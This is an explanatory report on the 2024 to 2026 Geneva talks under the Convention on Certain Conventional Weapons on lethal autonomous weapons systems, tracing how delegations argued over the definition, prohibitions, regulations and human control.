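# The 2024 Geneva Expert Sessions on Lethal Autonomous Weapons

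## The Group's mandate, the March session and the first draft

Government delegations met in Geneva for a total of two weeks in March and August 2024 to work on possible international rules for weapons that select and strike targets by themselves. They read once through a draft by their chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, but agreed on none of it, and the work continued into 2025 and 2026.

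An army unit might launch a small drone with an explosive charge to circle over twenty square kilometres of farmland for two hours. Its camera feeds software that holds a general description of a tank, called a "target profile", and the drone dives when something below fits the profile closely enough. The soldiers chose the area, the two hours and the profile, but not the particular tank or the moment of the strike, and they may learn only afterwards what the drone hit. The British campaign group Article 36, in *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024), says the key feature of an autonomous weapon is that sensor processing determines the exact object, time and place of the strike after the last human decision. A drone whose pilot watches the video and fires is outside the category, even if it flies itself home. A drone is harder to classify if it shows its operator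 each target and waits for a click, but the operator clicks within a second without really looking. Delegates call this "nominal human input", meaning a human action after activation that is too slight to count as judgement or control.

Such weapons are officially called lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), though many states and groups drop the word "lethal". The talks centre on international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. Under its rule of distinction, the drone may strike the tank but not a combine harvester that looks like one from above. Under proportionality, the attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians, such as a family sheltering beside the tank, would be excessive relative to the military gain. Commanders must also take precautions when planning and carrying out an attack, including calling it off if the facts change. Applying these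 rules depends on the facts at the place and time of the attack, when nobody is looking through the drone's camera.

### The convention and its Group

States adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 1980 to deal with weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. The convention contains general provisions, while its protocols set the bans and limits for particular types of weapon. The five protocols so far cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. A treaty on autonomous weapons would most naturally be a sixth protocol. According to the United Nations' *Chair's summary* (2024) of the August session, a number of delegations asked for one.

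The convention's great strength is its membership. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a 2025 briefing by In den Bosch, counts 128 High Contracting Parties (states that have joined the convention), including all the major military powers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. States outside the convention, the Red Cross, UN bodies, academics and campaign groups attend as observers and have no part in decisions. In August 2024, 75 High Contracting Parties and 19 non-governmental organizations took part.

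Discussion of autonomous weapons in this forum began with informal meetings of experts. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists three, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The PIR Center's *Chapter 7. Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* (2024) notes that their mandate did not indicate an intended outcome. At the end of 2016 the convention's Fifth Review Conference, a stocktaking that the parties hold about every five years, set up the Group of Governmental Experts (the Group), open to all parties. The Group began work in 2017 and in 2019 agreed on eleven guiding principles, the first of which affirms that IHL applies fully to these weapons.

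### What the parties asked for in November 2023

In 2022 the parties told the Group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" and to report to their next annual meeting. A year later they gave it a new mandate, set out in the United Nations' *Final report* (2023), to formulate, again by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", along with "other possible measures". The Group would meet formally for ten days a year, or at most thirty days over three years. It was to finish "preferably before the end of 2025" and report to the Seventh Review Conference in 2026.

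In den Bosch later called this a carefully crafted formula, and it deliberately left much undecided. An "instrument" can be a binding protocol, a political declaration or a set of guidelines without legal force. "Elements" are building blocks, so the Group could do its job without writing a treaty. The mandate also used the verb "formulate", where supporters of a treaty would have preferred "negotiate".

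Governments interpreted the mandate according to what they wanted from it. Russia, in its submission to the UN Secretary-General, welcomed a "discussion mandate". Norway asked the Group to write its elements in a form suitable for a binding treaty, and France (2024) had in mind an instrument that could become an additional protocol. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, argued that after more than ten years of discussion, anything short of a mandate to negotiate was no meaningful advance. The Chair, In den Bosch, took a middle position. He described the mandate in *GGE LAWS Statement Chair Vienna AWS Conference* as more specific and ambitious than earlier ones, and in 2025 he acknowledged that a legally binding instrument went beyond it. The vague wording let every state accept the mandate in 2023, but it postponed the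 dispute. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at the Review Conference of November 2026, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and the parties settled for "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

A smaller change in the mandate shaped the daily work. Until 2023 the Group had to adopt a report by consensus every year. *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW* (Varella, 2024) quotes Austria's delegate recalling that the last one was adopted "in a room deprived of oxygen, very late, under time pressure". From 2024 the Chair only had to brief the annual meeting. This left more time for the core of the mandate, according to in den Bosch's *GGE LAWS Briefing UN Disarmament Commission*. But it also removed the one point each year when governments had to show what they could accept. Because a summary in the Chair's name commits no government,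 disagreements could now be left unaddressed until 2026.

### Pressure from outside

The parties also faced pressure from outside the Group. On 5 October 2023, six weeks before the parties settled the mandate, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) jointly appealed to states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. The UN General Assembly then passed resolution 78/241, on Austria's initiative, which put the subject on the Assembly's own agenda and asked the Secretary-General to collect views on these weapons. Stop Killer Robots (2024), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted 91 replies when it published its overview. In his report, which followed in July 2024 between the Group's two sessions, the Secretary-General repeated the call for a treaty by 2026.

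The Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block it. That made it a plausible alternative if the Geneva talks failed, and Russia saw it as a threat. Russia voted against the resolution and called moving the issue to any other forum, including the UN, counterproductive. The European Union (2024) also wanted the work to stay under the CCW, but it expected results there. Simon Cleobury, who analysed the March session for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy in *Signs of Progress Towards LAWS Regulation* (2024), thought the mounting pressure had helped delegates focus.

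### Questions, replies and the week in March

In den Bosch began with informal consultations and then circulated a timetable with three topics: characterizations and definitions; the application of IHL, including its relation to human control and judgement; and risk mitigation and confidence-building. He sent delegations guiding questions on each topic and invited written replies. The replies gave him states' own wording to work with, and the request pushed governments to settle their positions before they arrived. But the choice of questions risked leaving subjects out. Ethics and human rights law had no heading of their own, and in August Austria, Brazil, Switzerland and others complained that the draft omitted them. In den Bosch explained in 2025 that some subjects got little or no time because the mandate was narrow and there were few meeting days. That is a fair reason, but the timetable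 still affected the content.

The convention's support unit gathered the replies into one compilation so that delegations could compare positions before the discussions began. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the compilation under 1 March, the Friday before the session opened, which left delegations only a weekend to read other governments' answers and get new instructions from their capitals.

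During the session, from 4 to 8 March, the Chair put summaries of the replies on a screen, topic by topic, for the delegations to discuss. This was meant to keep speakers on wording, and it seems to have worked. Acheson (2024) counted the focus on specific text as the week's good news in *Red Flags of Automating Violence*, a report for Reaching Critical Will that is otherwise bitterly critical of Russia, Israel and the United States. Cleobury felt that the Group "was finally getting down to business". But descriptions of the text on the screen differed. In den Bosch called it a set of summaries of replies, meant to support the discussion, while Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons initiates its work for 2024* (2024) said that delegates would be commenting on draft text for an instrument. A government that had answered a questionnaire in February may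 therefore have been unsure in March whether it was already editing a treaty.

On the first topic, some delegations insisted on a precise definition of LAWS, others accepted a looser "characterization", and a few thought they could discuss rules without either. In den Bosch wanted at least a common understanding of which weapons they were discussing. Most delegations wanted to establish which risks they meant (humanitarian, ethical, security, geopolitical or technical) before discussing remedies. The GCSP asked for more attention to automation bias, the human tendency to defer to a machine's suggestions. Research shows that this bias grows as the machine becomes more autonomous.

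The discussion of law was the most consequential, because the Chair drew from it a sequence of three questions that he called "boxes": how existing IHL applies to LAWS, what practical measures would ensure that armed forces use them in compliance with it, and whether, given the answers, new law is needed. The order was logical and also good chairmanship, since it started with existing IHL, which most delegations accepted applies in full, and left the bitter dispute over new law until last. States that wanted a treaty had reason to worry that the Group would spend its thirty days on the first two boxes. In June the ICRC was already urging the Group to move beyond restating existing rules.

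### The camps

Cleobury found the same camps in March as at earlier meetings. The most cautious camp doubted that new regulation was needed at all. Russia belongs in this camp. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* explains that Russia's March working paper rests on the view that existing law is enough and that each state decides for itself how humans remain accountable. According to Acheson, American delegates argued that the problem is the misuse of a weapon rather than the weapon itself, and Israeli delegates denied that anyone can define a level of human interaction below which a weapon is inherently unlawful. Some other states did not reject negotiations but wanted more discussion first.

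A growing group of states, including many EU and NATO members, backed the two-tier approach, which would prohibit LAWS that cannot be used in compliance with IHL and regulate all others. Bulgaria, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and Norway submitted a joint paper along these lines. The Group of 15, an informal alliance of Latin American, African and Asian states that had sixteen members by August, pressed for a comprehensive binding treaty. The ICRC, an observer, asked in *Future generations must be protected from the serious risks* (2024) for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with binding limits on all others.

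These camps overlap more than their labels suggest, because what the rules would contain is a separate question from what legal force they would have. "Two-tier" describes only the content. Norway wanted two tiers and wording fit for a treaty, but another government could support the same two tiers in a declaration. The United States is hard to place for the same reason. The list of papers in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes draft articles on "prohibitions and other regulatory measures" that it sponsored with Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and five others. The title bases those prohibitions on IHL, and the United States could accept the term "prohibition" on those terms.

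### From the Chair's summary to the rolling text

On 3 April, In den Bosch issued his summary of the March session and a programme for the months until August. The summary recorded the week's results, and because it was his own document, no delegation could hold it up. Its weakness is visible in the April briefing he based on it, which attributes views to "most", "many" or "some" delegations without naming any state. Because the Group works by consensus, it matters a good deal whether "some delegations" means three small states or Russia and the United States.

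Online consultations followed on 7 May, 17 May and 7 June, first on the characterization of LAWS and then on IHL. They let governments try out wording without the formality of a session, and the Chair supplied background papers on the existing protocols, existing law and possible further measures. Only High Contracting Parties took part, and observers had a separate consultation on 6 June. According to Varella's (2024) *Report of the Informal Consultation with Observers to the CCW*, the ICRC, Stop Killer Robots and Article 36 objected to this separation because earlier chairs had consulted states and observers together. In den Bosch promised to consider the objection and said that observers could take part in August as they had in March. Private talks may make it easier for governments to change position, but they also meant that the ICRC's lawyers were not there to point out gaps in the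 wording states were testing.

The draft came on 26 July, a month before the second session. In den Bosch called it a rolling text, meaning that he would revise it as discussion went on and that nothing in it would count as agreed until everything was. He had built it from the replies to his questions, the March debate and the consultations, and he later described it as his "best guess" at what a set of elements could look like. Because they were working from a single draft, delegations had to say which words they could not accept and what they would replace them with. In den Bosch also took a risk in the opening lines, which presented the formulations as ones on which the Group had provisionally found consensus, although the Group had yet to read the draft in session. Article 36, which sent delegations a copy with its comments in red, welcomed much of the content and predicted that states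 would weaken it in August.

The draft had six headings. The first section gave a working characterization of LAWS and a short list of things outside it. Two brief sections followed, one on control and human judgement and one on the continuing force of IHL. The longest section used the two-tier approach, setting out which weapons and uses are forbidden and then giving states duties for the rest, including limits on targets, area and duration, and training for operators. A section on further measures covered testing, legal reviews of weapons and checks for bias in data. In den Bosch classed these measures as risk mitigation and confidence-building, though they did not include exchanges of information between governments, which diplomats usually mean by confidence-building. The last section covered accountability, which had not been a separate topic in March. It kept humans answerable for decisions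 to use force and obliged states to have internal channels for reporting possible violations.

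## Saying what a lethal autonomous weapon is

The March dispute over how exactly to define LAWS mattered because any instrument's rules would apply only to the weapons described in its opening passage. Governments worried about their missile defences had reason to want narrow, exact wording, while those that wanted a treaty had reason to keep the wording broad and separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones later. The ICRC defended broad wording in a March 2025 debate, transcribed in the United Nations' *2nd Meeting* (2025). It pointed out that a weapon that fits the characterization is not automatically illegal, since the two-tier approach settles that separately. In den Bosch chose a "working characterization", which let the Group discuss rules before anyone had accepted a definition.

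At the online consultation on 7 May, the parties discussed two candidate definitions, both of which Varella records. The first described a weapons system that "can select and engage a target without human intervention". The second described "a fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance", intended for combat and support missions "without any involvement of the operator".

The second candidate is far narrower. The phrase "without any involvement" would exclude the tank-hunting drone over the farmland, because the soldiers who choose its search area, flight time and target profile are involved in its mission. "Other than ordnance" arguably also excludes it, because a drone that carries an explosive charge into a tank is itself a munition. The ICRC objected that "fully autonomous" would confine regulation to a small class of weapons and make it largely ineffective. In den Bosch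 told observers in June that the first candidate had received more support, and the ICRC, Article 36 and Stop Killer Robots also backed it.

### The July wording, clause by clause

The draft of 26 July built on the first candidate. It characterized LAWS as "a weapon system that, after activation, can select and engage a target" with no further intervention by a human operator. This is close to the definition in the Pentagon's directive, which covers a system that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in Sari, 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

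Everyone took "engage" to mean using force against a target, but "select" was harder to define. Sari explains that in NATO doctrine, selection is a long process. Political leaders approve broad sets of targets, staff officers research candidates, lawyers check them, commanders rank them, and someone confirms the target's identity just before firing. No deployed weapon does all of this. The farmland drone does only the last step, matching what its sensors detect to its target profile. The July wording left unclear whether "select" meant only that step or also the earlier human choice of what to look for.

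Launching a weapon is already a human intervention, so without the words "after activation" and "further", a government could argue that every weapon needs human intervention. The word "can" made the test about what a weapon is able to do, and this word became important again in 2026.

A second sentence extended the description to weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation", and so operate without human involvement and judgement suited to the context. A third excluded autonomous systems that are not weapons, manually guided or remote-controlled munitions, mines, and unexploded ordnance. Most of these exclusions were redundant, because a munition that someone steers to its target never met the main description. The exception was mines, which Article 36 noted do fit the description, though it accepted leaving them to the treaties that already cover them. Sari disagrees, arguing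 that a mine selects nothing because it reacts to whatever sets it off and doesn't compare candidates. A final sentence allowed states to refine the whole passage later.

### Three revisions in a week

When the session opened on 26 August, most delegations broadly agreed with the main sentence. In den Bosch still revised the characterization on 27, 28 and 30 August, according to Reaching Critical Will's document list.

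The revision of 27 August seems to have been the most popular. According to the United Nations summary of the session, a number of delegations asked on the last day to go back to it because it seemed to have wide support in the room and because the newest text had lost elements such as nominal human input. The revision of 28 August, which Sari quotes, put "identify" before the two existing verbs and also covered systems that merely "support the accomplishment of these tasks". Read literally, that phrase would have included software that recommends targets to an officer but does not fire. Sari distinguishes such software from autonomous weapons because it does not fire, and the phrase was gone by November. The revision of 30 August was longer and, in Varella's account, confusing. It contained language from closed consultations that the full Group had never discussed.

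Delegations split most clearly that week over the word "lethal". New Zealand, Austria, Brazil, Canada, Costa Rica, Guatemala, Panama, Peru and Switzerland were among those who opposed it. Opponents argued that the term has no basis in IHL, that death is a consequence of using a weapon rather than a property of the weapon, and that the convention also protects people from excessive injury. For example, a drone that wrecks a civilian pumping station can break the law even if it kills nobody.

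Israel, China and India wanted to keep the word "lethal", mainly to limit the talks to armed conflict. Israel warned that without it the debate could spread to law enforcement, which the convention does not cover. Austria replied that these systems will appear in all kinds of settings, and that this was one of the biggest problems with them. Others who wanted to keep the word pointed out that the Group's mandate uses it, and hoped that keeping it would protect defensive systems from a prohibition. The mandate argument is sound but limited. The argument about defensive systems is weaker, because a gun that shoots down an aircraft may well kill the crew.

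In den Bosch tried to keep the word "lethal" by adding a footnote. It would have distinguished what a weapon does on a given occasion from what it is able to do, and would have covered any system able to kill or injure people, or to damage or destroy objects. The Group considered the footnote at length but did not agree on it.

The dispute over the word "military" was about the same boundary. The word entered the draft during the week despite concerns from Australia, Brazil, Costa Rica, Cuba and Panama. Its supporters again wanted to limit the scope to armed conflict. Costa Rica complained that each new version pushed the subject further into "a very militaristic-type sphere", and Colombia agreed that these weapons would have uses beyond war. Amnesty International, an observer, said that weapons regularly pass from the battlefield to police and border forces. Dual-use systems, which have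 both civilian and military purposes, made the boundary even harder to draw. Some delegations similarly worried that a proposal to add "as part of an attack" might narrow the scope too much.

The argument for keeping the sentence on nominal human input was that it closed a loophole. If any human action after activation takes a weapon out of the category, a manufacturer could avoid the category by adding a button. The argument against was that delegations read the term differently, and some thought it belonged with the rules on applying IHL or in the prohibitions. The term was indeed unclear. Nobody had said how quick or ill-informed an approval must be to count as nominal, and an officer who approves a strike in two seconds may be careless or may be responding to an incoming missile. But moving the idea into the rules would leave the loophole open, because those rules apply only to weapons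 that the characterization already covers. In den Bosch left the sentence out on 30 August, and not everyone agreed.

There was considerable support for replacing "operator" with "user" or "human user", on the grounds that an operator might be another machine. The ICRC later added that "human user" also covers the commanders who plan and decide on attacks. The American directive rules out machine operators by defining an operator as a person.

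Before the session closed on 30 August, In den Bosch named four issues the Group still had to resolve. One was when in a weapon's life cycle autonomy appears. For example, if a crew normally fires a gun by hand and switches it to automatic only under attack, the gun might count as LAWS from the day engineers build in the automatic mode, or only while that mode is on. The other three were the distinction between military and dual-use systems, the meaning of lethality, and whether to list weapons that the characterization would not cover. The four did not include the word "identify", although the Group spent much of the following year on it.

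### The argument over "identify"

The text of 8 November 2024 described LAWS as "an integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components" that could "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. Article 36's *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons* quotes the 26 November version, in which the system does this "without intervention by a human user in the execution of these tasks". Article 36 thought the definition broadly right but feared that "integrated" could mean a single physical unit. A launcher that takes its targets from a radar and a computer elsewhere might then fall outside the definition. Sierra Leone and the ICRC raised the same objection in March 2025. Germany wanted "further" restored before "intervention", since otherwise only fully autonomous weapons would qualify and the two-tier approach would have nothing to apply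 to.

The "and/or" was the larger problem. Israel, Singapore and the Republic of Korea wanted the three functions to be cumulative, so that a weapon would have to identify, select and engage by itself. Israel gave the example of a homing missile, which soldiers launch towards a particular target and which then recognizes the target's signal and steers into it. Because the missile identifies and engages, the "or" could bring in munitions that armies have used for decades. Ireland, Brazil, Mexico, Switzerland, Sierra Leone and the ICRC feared that if a weapon had to do all three, a state could say its weapon was not autonomous because soldiers had done the identifying when they wrote the target profile.

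Each side was right given what it meant by "identify". Israel meant the machine's recognition of an object in front of it, and on that meaning a definition using "or" would cover too many weapons. The ICRC meant the human work of drawing up a target profile, and called the machine's matching of an object to that profile "selection". On that meaning, a definition using "and" would cover almost no weapons. Supporters of "and" cited the Group's 2019 report as precedent, but Sari points out that the report speaks of "identification, selection or engagement".

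In den Bosch first tried removing the word "identify". The text of 12 May 2025 covered a system "that can select and engage a target", on the reasoning that selection already includes identification. Many delegations liked the shorter formula because it left fewer loopholes. Others insisted that identification and selection are separate phases of targeting, and worried that the shorter formula would blur the line between LAWS and weapons outside the Group's remit. A draft that the Group discussed on 5 September 2025 therefore restored "identify" and added a definition proposed by the ICRC. Under that definition, a system identifies when it scans an environment for potential targets and matches a person or object to a predetermined profile, though the ICRC had called this matching "selection" six months earlier.

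The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025, kept the three verbs and dropped the definition. It described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A new sub-paragraph A added that a weapon stays inside the characterization even if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". This was a fair compromise, since the cumulative camp got its "and" while the other camp got a sentence that stops a state from claiming that a human-written target profile exempts its weapon.

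Other disputes were resolved less neatly. The word "functionally" addressed the concern about a single physical unit, and the text returned to "operator" in place of "user". The characterization did not include the word "military", but an opening phrase limited it to the scope of the convention. That phrase was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed words. The text did not list any exclusions, but sub-paragraph C noted that states might exclude certain types of system later.

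The word "lethal" stayed in the text. In March 2025 Sierra Leone, Peru and Colombia were willing to accept it if the text explained it broadly, while Israel warned that any attempt to define it could break the Group's consensus. The May 2025 draft defined it as "the capacity to cause death to a person", but In den Bosch removed that definition in September. Sub-paragraph B of the December version says that a system still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon if someone can use it without loss of life, for instance to destroy objects or cause injury. Opponents of the word therefore got most of what they wanted in substance.

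### Four weapons under three wordings

The table and the paragraphs after it apply the texts to particular weapons to show what the changes did. These readings are the author's own, and neither the Chair nor the Group has endorsed them.

| Weapon | July 2024 | 8 November 2024 | 18 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's automatic defence gun | In, unless "lethal" spares defensive weapons | In, with the same doubt | In |
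| Remotely piloted drone | Out | Out, though its homing missile may be in | Out |
| Weapon whose operator merely approves each strike | In, through nominal human input | Out | Out |
| Simple mine | Out, by name | Unclear | Probably out |

The gun is modelled on the Phalanx, which the US Navy has used since 1980 and more than twenty other states have adopted. Its radar searches for incoming missiles and aircraft, and the system evaluates the threats, tracks them and fires with no operator input during the engagement. These actions satisfy the verbs of all three texts. In 2018, however, the United Kingdom said that such guns detect targets by parameters that a person has set and do not select them by their own reasoning. Sub-paragraph A of the December 2025 text makes that position hard to maintain, and sub-paragraph B makes it hard to claim that a gun for destroying missiles is not lethal.

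A piloted drone falls outside every version of the definition because a person selects the target and fires. If the pilot launches a homing missile at a particular truck, however, the missile arguably identifies and engages the truck, which was enough under the November 2024 wording because of the word "or". The ICRC read the same sentence as requiring selection in every case, which would exclude the missile. The December wording explicitly requires selection, but sub-paragraph A makes the missile's status less clear, since a pilot who designates a truck has in a sense set the parameters of the target.

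The change affects the third weapon, whose operator clicks within a second, the most. Under the main sentence of the July 2024 definition, that click is a further intervention, so only the nominal-input sentence covers the weapon. With that sentence removed in August, the click excludes the weapon from the definition, however little the operator has looked at. This seems the most serious loss of August 2024, because a state could avoid the rules by adding this one feature.

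The July text excluded mines by name. The main sentence of the November text does not, so whether it covers them depends on whether a pressure plate "selects" the foot that treads on it. By December, the definition also required a weapon to identify its target, which a plain pressure mine does not do. But a mine that fires only when its sensors detect the sound and vibration of a tank does match what it senses to a profile, so without a list of exclusions, the definition could well cover it.

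### The wording of 2026

At the March 2026 session, some delegations warned that the December text was broad enough to cover existing fire-and-forget weapons, such as homing missiles, that armed forces can use lawfully. In den Bosch responded on 5 March by adding a second sentence to sub-paragraph A, which he refined in the 5 June version. Under that sentence, a system falls outside the characterization when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". This clearly excludes the pilot's missile, but "group of targets" opened a new gap because "all tanks in this valley" could count as a group.

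The passage became paragraph 25 of the Group's final report and stayed unsettled almost to the end. UNODA (2026) lists a separate set of suggestions from the Chair on that paragraph, dated 31 August. The transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that on 3 September, with a day and a half left, the Chair asked delegations to leave the paragraph alone while he was still thinking about it.

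The next evening, before the report was adopted, In den Bosch read into the record how the Group understood the paragraph. The United Nations transcript of 4 September gives the main points. The words "is capable of" govern the whole description. The description does not depend on what a system was designed for or on its primary function. The Group had considered proposals to include such criteria and had not adopted them. A "specific group of targets" means one that the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they name only a category and the system works out which objects belong to it, the system still fits the description.

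These understandings close the valley gap and leave little room for exempting the ship's gun because its purpose is defensive. They may also cover some weapons that nominal human input would otherwise exclude. If the weapon with the one-second click could also fire without the click, it is capable of engaging a target without intervention, whether or not its operator clicks. That last inference is again the author's own, and a government could keep such a weapon outside the definition by building the approval step in permanently.

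The Group adopted the report by consensus that night. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that the convention's 128 parties had agreed on the basic elements for defining these weapons. Türkiye joined the consensus but stated for the record that it regards paragraph 25 as a description that does not prejudge what states may understand by the term in future.

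## Deciding what to prohibit and what to regulate

The argument over definitions reflected a deeper one about whether the weapons inside the definition need any new rules. Russia maintained that they do not. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate still saw no convincing case for further restrictions or prohibitions, but called human control important for complying with IHL.

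Russia, Israel and the United States had made similar arguments in March 2024. Acheson gives the fullest account of these arguments, which can be considered separately from the hostile commentary that accompanies them. Russian delegates said that autonomous weapons are no different from other weapons. American delegates said that their forces already operate fully autonomous weapons lawfully, and that many systems some governments want to outlaw are in use "without legal controversy". They added that no weapon can distinguish civilians from combatants. Israel said that IHL gives no basis for treating a lawful military objective differently because the weapon attacking it is autonomous.

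The argument that existing law is enough has some merit. IHL binds people whatever technology they use, and navies have run automatic defence guns under the existing rules for more than forty years. Switzerland replied that the Group had spent ten years on the subject because machines would be making life-and-death decisions that only humans had made before. Austria thought that limits might have to come partly from human rights law and ethics, and that states might need new law. The ICRC's view is that existing IHL does not provide all the answers, and according to Varella, 16 states repeated this view in August 2024.

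The American comparison with other weapons overlooks when soldiers have to distinguish civilians from combatants. A rifle cannot tell a farmer from a soldier, but the person firing it can usually look. The soldiers who launch the farmland drone have to make that distinction entirely beforehand. Existing IHL requires them to take care in doing so but doesn't specify how large an area is too large, so each army currently decides for itself. Austria warned in September 2026 that "a myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. Whether IHL suffices therefore depends a good deal on whether armies can be trusted to reach similar answers separately.

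### The two tiers in the July text

Under the two-tier approach, states would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. A drone that attacks anything warm might be banned, and the farmland drone might be regulated. The approach had broad support in August 2024. Russia called it premature and doubted that an agreement needed the words "prohibit" or "restrict" at all.

Russia, the seven European governments and the ten governments behind the draft articles had given In den Bosch differing proposals. Pakistan submitted elements of its own, and its delegates later defended the stronger wording on human control and predictability.

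The July text contained five prohibitions. Article 36 judged that the first four reflect existing IHL, though Israel later disputed part of the fourth. The last column shows what happened to each prohibition in the December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS.

| Prohibition in July 2024 | Relation to existing IHL | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| LAWS that cannot comply with IHL | Restates it | Kept |
| LAWS that cause unnecessary suffering or are inherently indiscriminate | Restates it | Kept |
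| Making civilians or civilian objects the target | Restates it | Kept |
| Use when nobody can anticipate and control the effects | Largely restates it | Kept, with "limited" in place of "controlled" |
| LAWS without appropriate control or human judgement | Arguably new | Turned from a ban into a condition of lawful use |

A ban on weapons that are already unlawful to use may seem to add little, and governments are unlikely to announce that their own weapons belong in the first tier. The December text made the ban more useful by including a clause against manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring such weapons, except in small numbers for training and countermeasures. Since IHL mainly governs what armed forces do in war, this clause would have added a peacetime duty. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 (한겨레21) that compares the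 June 2026 draft with the adopted report, lists the clause among the deletions.

For the second tier, the July text gave states six duties:

- keep appropriate control and human judgement over the weapon throughout its life cycle
- limit the types of target
- limit duration, area and scale, including by making sure that an operator can switch the weapon off or that it disables itself
- limit the number of engagements
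- stop the weapon from changing its own mission parameters without control and human judgement
- train the operators

For the farmland drone, this could mean a single strike, only against a tank, within two hours and an area of twenty square kilometres. The drone would disarm itself after two hours, and its software would prevent it from attacking a lorry if no tank appeared. The soldiers would know that a combine harvester can look like a tank from above.

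None of these duties set a numerical limit, so an army could in theory have complied by limiting a drone to one province and two months. Some delegations asked the Group to decide on specific limits, but the text was weakened instead, and by December 2025 "must" had become "should" for most of these measures. In September 2026 Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" and "inter alia" risked turning safeguards into options. Canada's reply implied that the measures were optional, since it did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC said in the same debate that the measures set no thresholds and already reflected military practice, so diluting them further would make them meaningless.

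The adopted report omits the limit on the number of engagements. Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC had asked to restore it, and the ICRC disagreed that it merely duplicated the limit on scale. 한겨레21 says the clause on mission parameters was also deleted. Some of it may remain, because Türkiye said on the last evening that sub-paragraph 36(d) does not rule out autonomous functions within human-authorized parameters.

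### Foreseeing what the weapon will do

The fourth prohibition, on effects that nobody can anticipate, seemed one of the least likely to be disputed. Article 36 traced it to a 2023 version of the draft articles from Australia and its partners, including the United States. But in March 2024 American delegates said that it is not necessarily possible to control the effects of any weapon. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, answered that control over effects is central to the ban on indiscriminate weapons.

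Open opposition to the clause emerged on 2 September 2026, two days before the talks ended. Israel wanted to keep only the word "limited". It said that IHL requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available before an attack, but does not make lawful use depend on foreseeing the weapon's effects. The United States called the clause redundant because another paragraph already required states to use LAWS lawfully. Austria said it could not understand the objections, since the clause had been in the text for a long time and no one had contested it. The clause was no longer in the report when the talks ended.

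Israel's position had some support in the wording of the law. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty with the main rules on attacks, forbids weapons whose effects an attacker cannot "limit" and does not mention anticipating them. But it is hard to see how a commander could limit effects without having a fair idea of what they would be. The American argument was also weak, because the same reasoning would remove nearly everything from the first tier.

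The dispute over "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" lasted longer. The July text required the effects of LAWS to be all four, to an "adequate" degree. 한겨레21 gives the example of a weapon that engineers train to recognize fighters with rifles, but that learns to recognize people holding something long and thin. It may then attack a civilian with an umbrella or a crutch. The four words were meant to address this kind of error. Testers need to predict it, and investigators need records to trace and explain it afterwards.

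In August 2024 Russia proposed deleting the sentence, arguing that these are not legal categories. The United States said that existing IHL does not require them and that they do not belong in a legal instrument. Many other delegations liked the idea but first wanted a shared understanding of the terms, which was a fair request. Russia's objection proves little, because a new instrument can create legal categories.

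The four words were missing from the December 2025 text but had returned by June 2026. In September Russia, India and Israel again said that terms such as "traceability" were unclear. A delegate from the University of Nottingham proposed defining traceability as recording, preserving and being able to reconstruct a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour, and explainability as understanding them under foreseeable conditions of use. Italy argued that such understanding helps people to find bias and prevent unintended engagements. Türkiye objected that absolute predictability is unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it.

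According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch had meanwhile removed "adequate" from the clause because delegations found it ambiguous. This may have hurt the clause's chances, because "adequate" had made clear that the standard was not absolute. None of the four terms survived. The remaining requirement, according to the Chair's description of the report, is that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of LAWS in different circumstances.

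### Human control and judgement

The July text called for "control" and "human judgement", without "human" before "control". In August 2024 many delegations wanted "human" before both nouns so that responsibility would stay within a human chain of command. Others said the Group had only ever agreed on "control" without the adjective. The December 2025 text reflected the first view and required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In September 2026 the order changed back to "control and human judgement".

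The order matters because if "control" comes second, it is unclear whether "human" still applies to it. Portugal and Pakistan feared that a machine could then exercise control. Panama argued that human control is also needed to establish who is legally responsible when an attack violates IHL.

Israel objected that "human judgement and control", read as a single concept, suggests that someone must supervise the weapon continuously. It said humans might instead exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its operating limits and the decision to activate it. The United Kingdom added that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that armed forces need. Singapore objected to a related Irish proposal that people should remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation, saying that no human could usefully intervene against missiles arriving within seconds.

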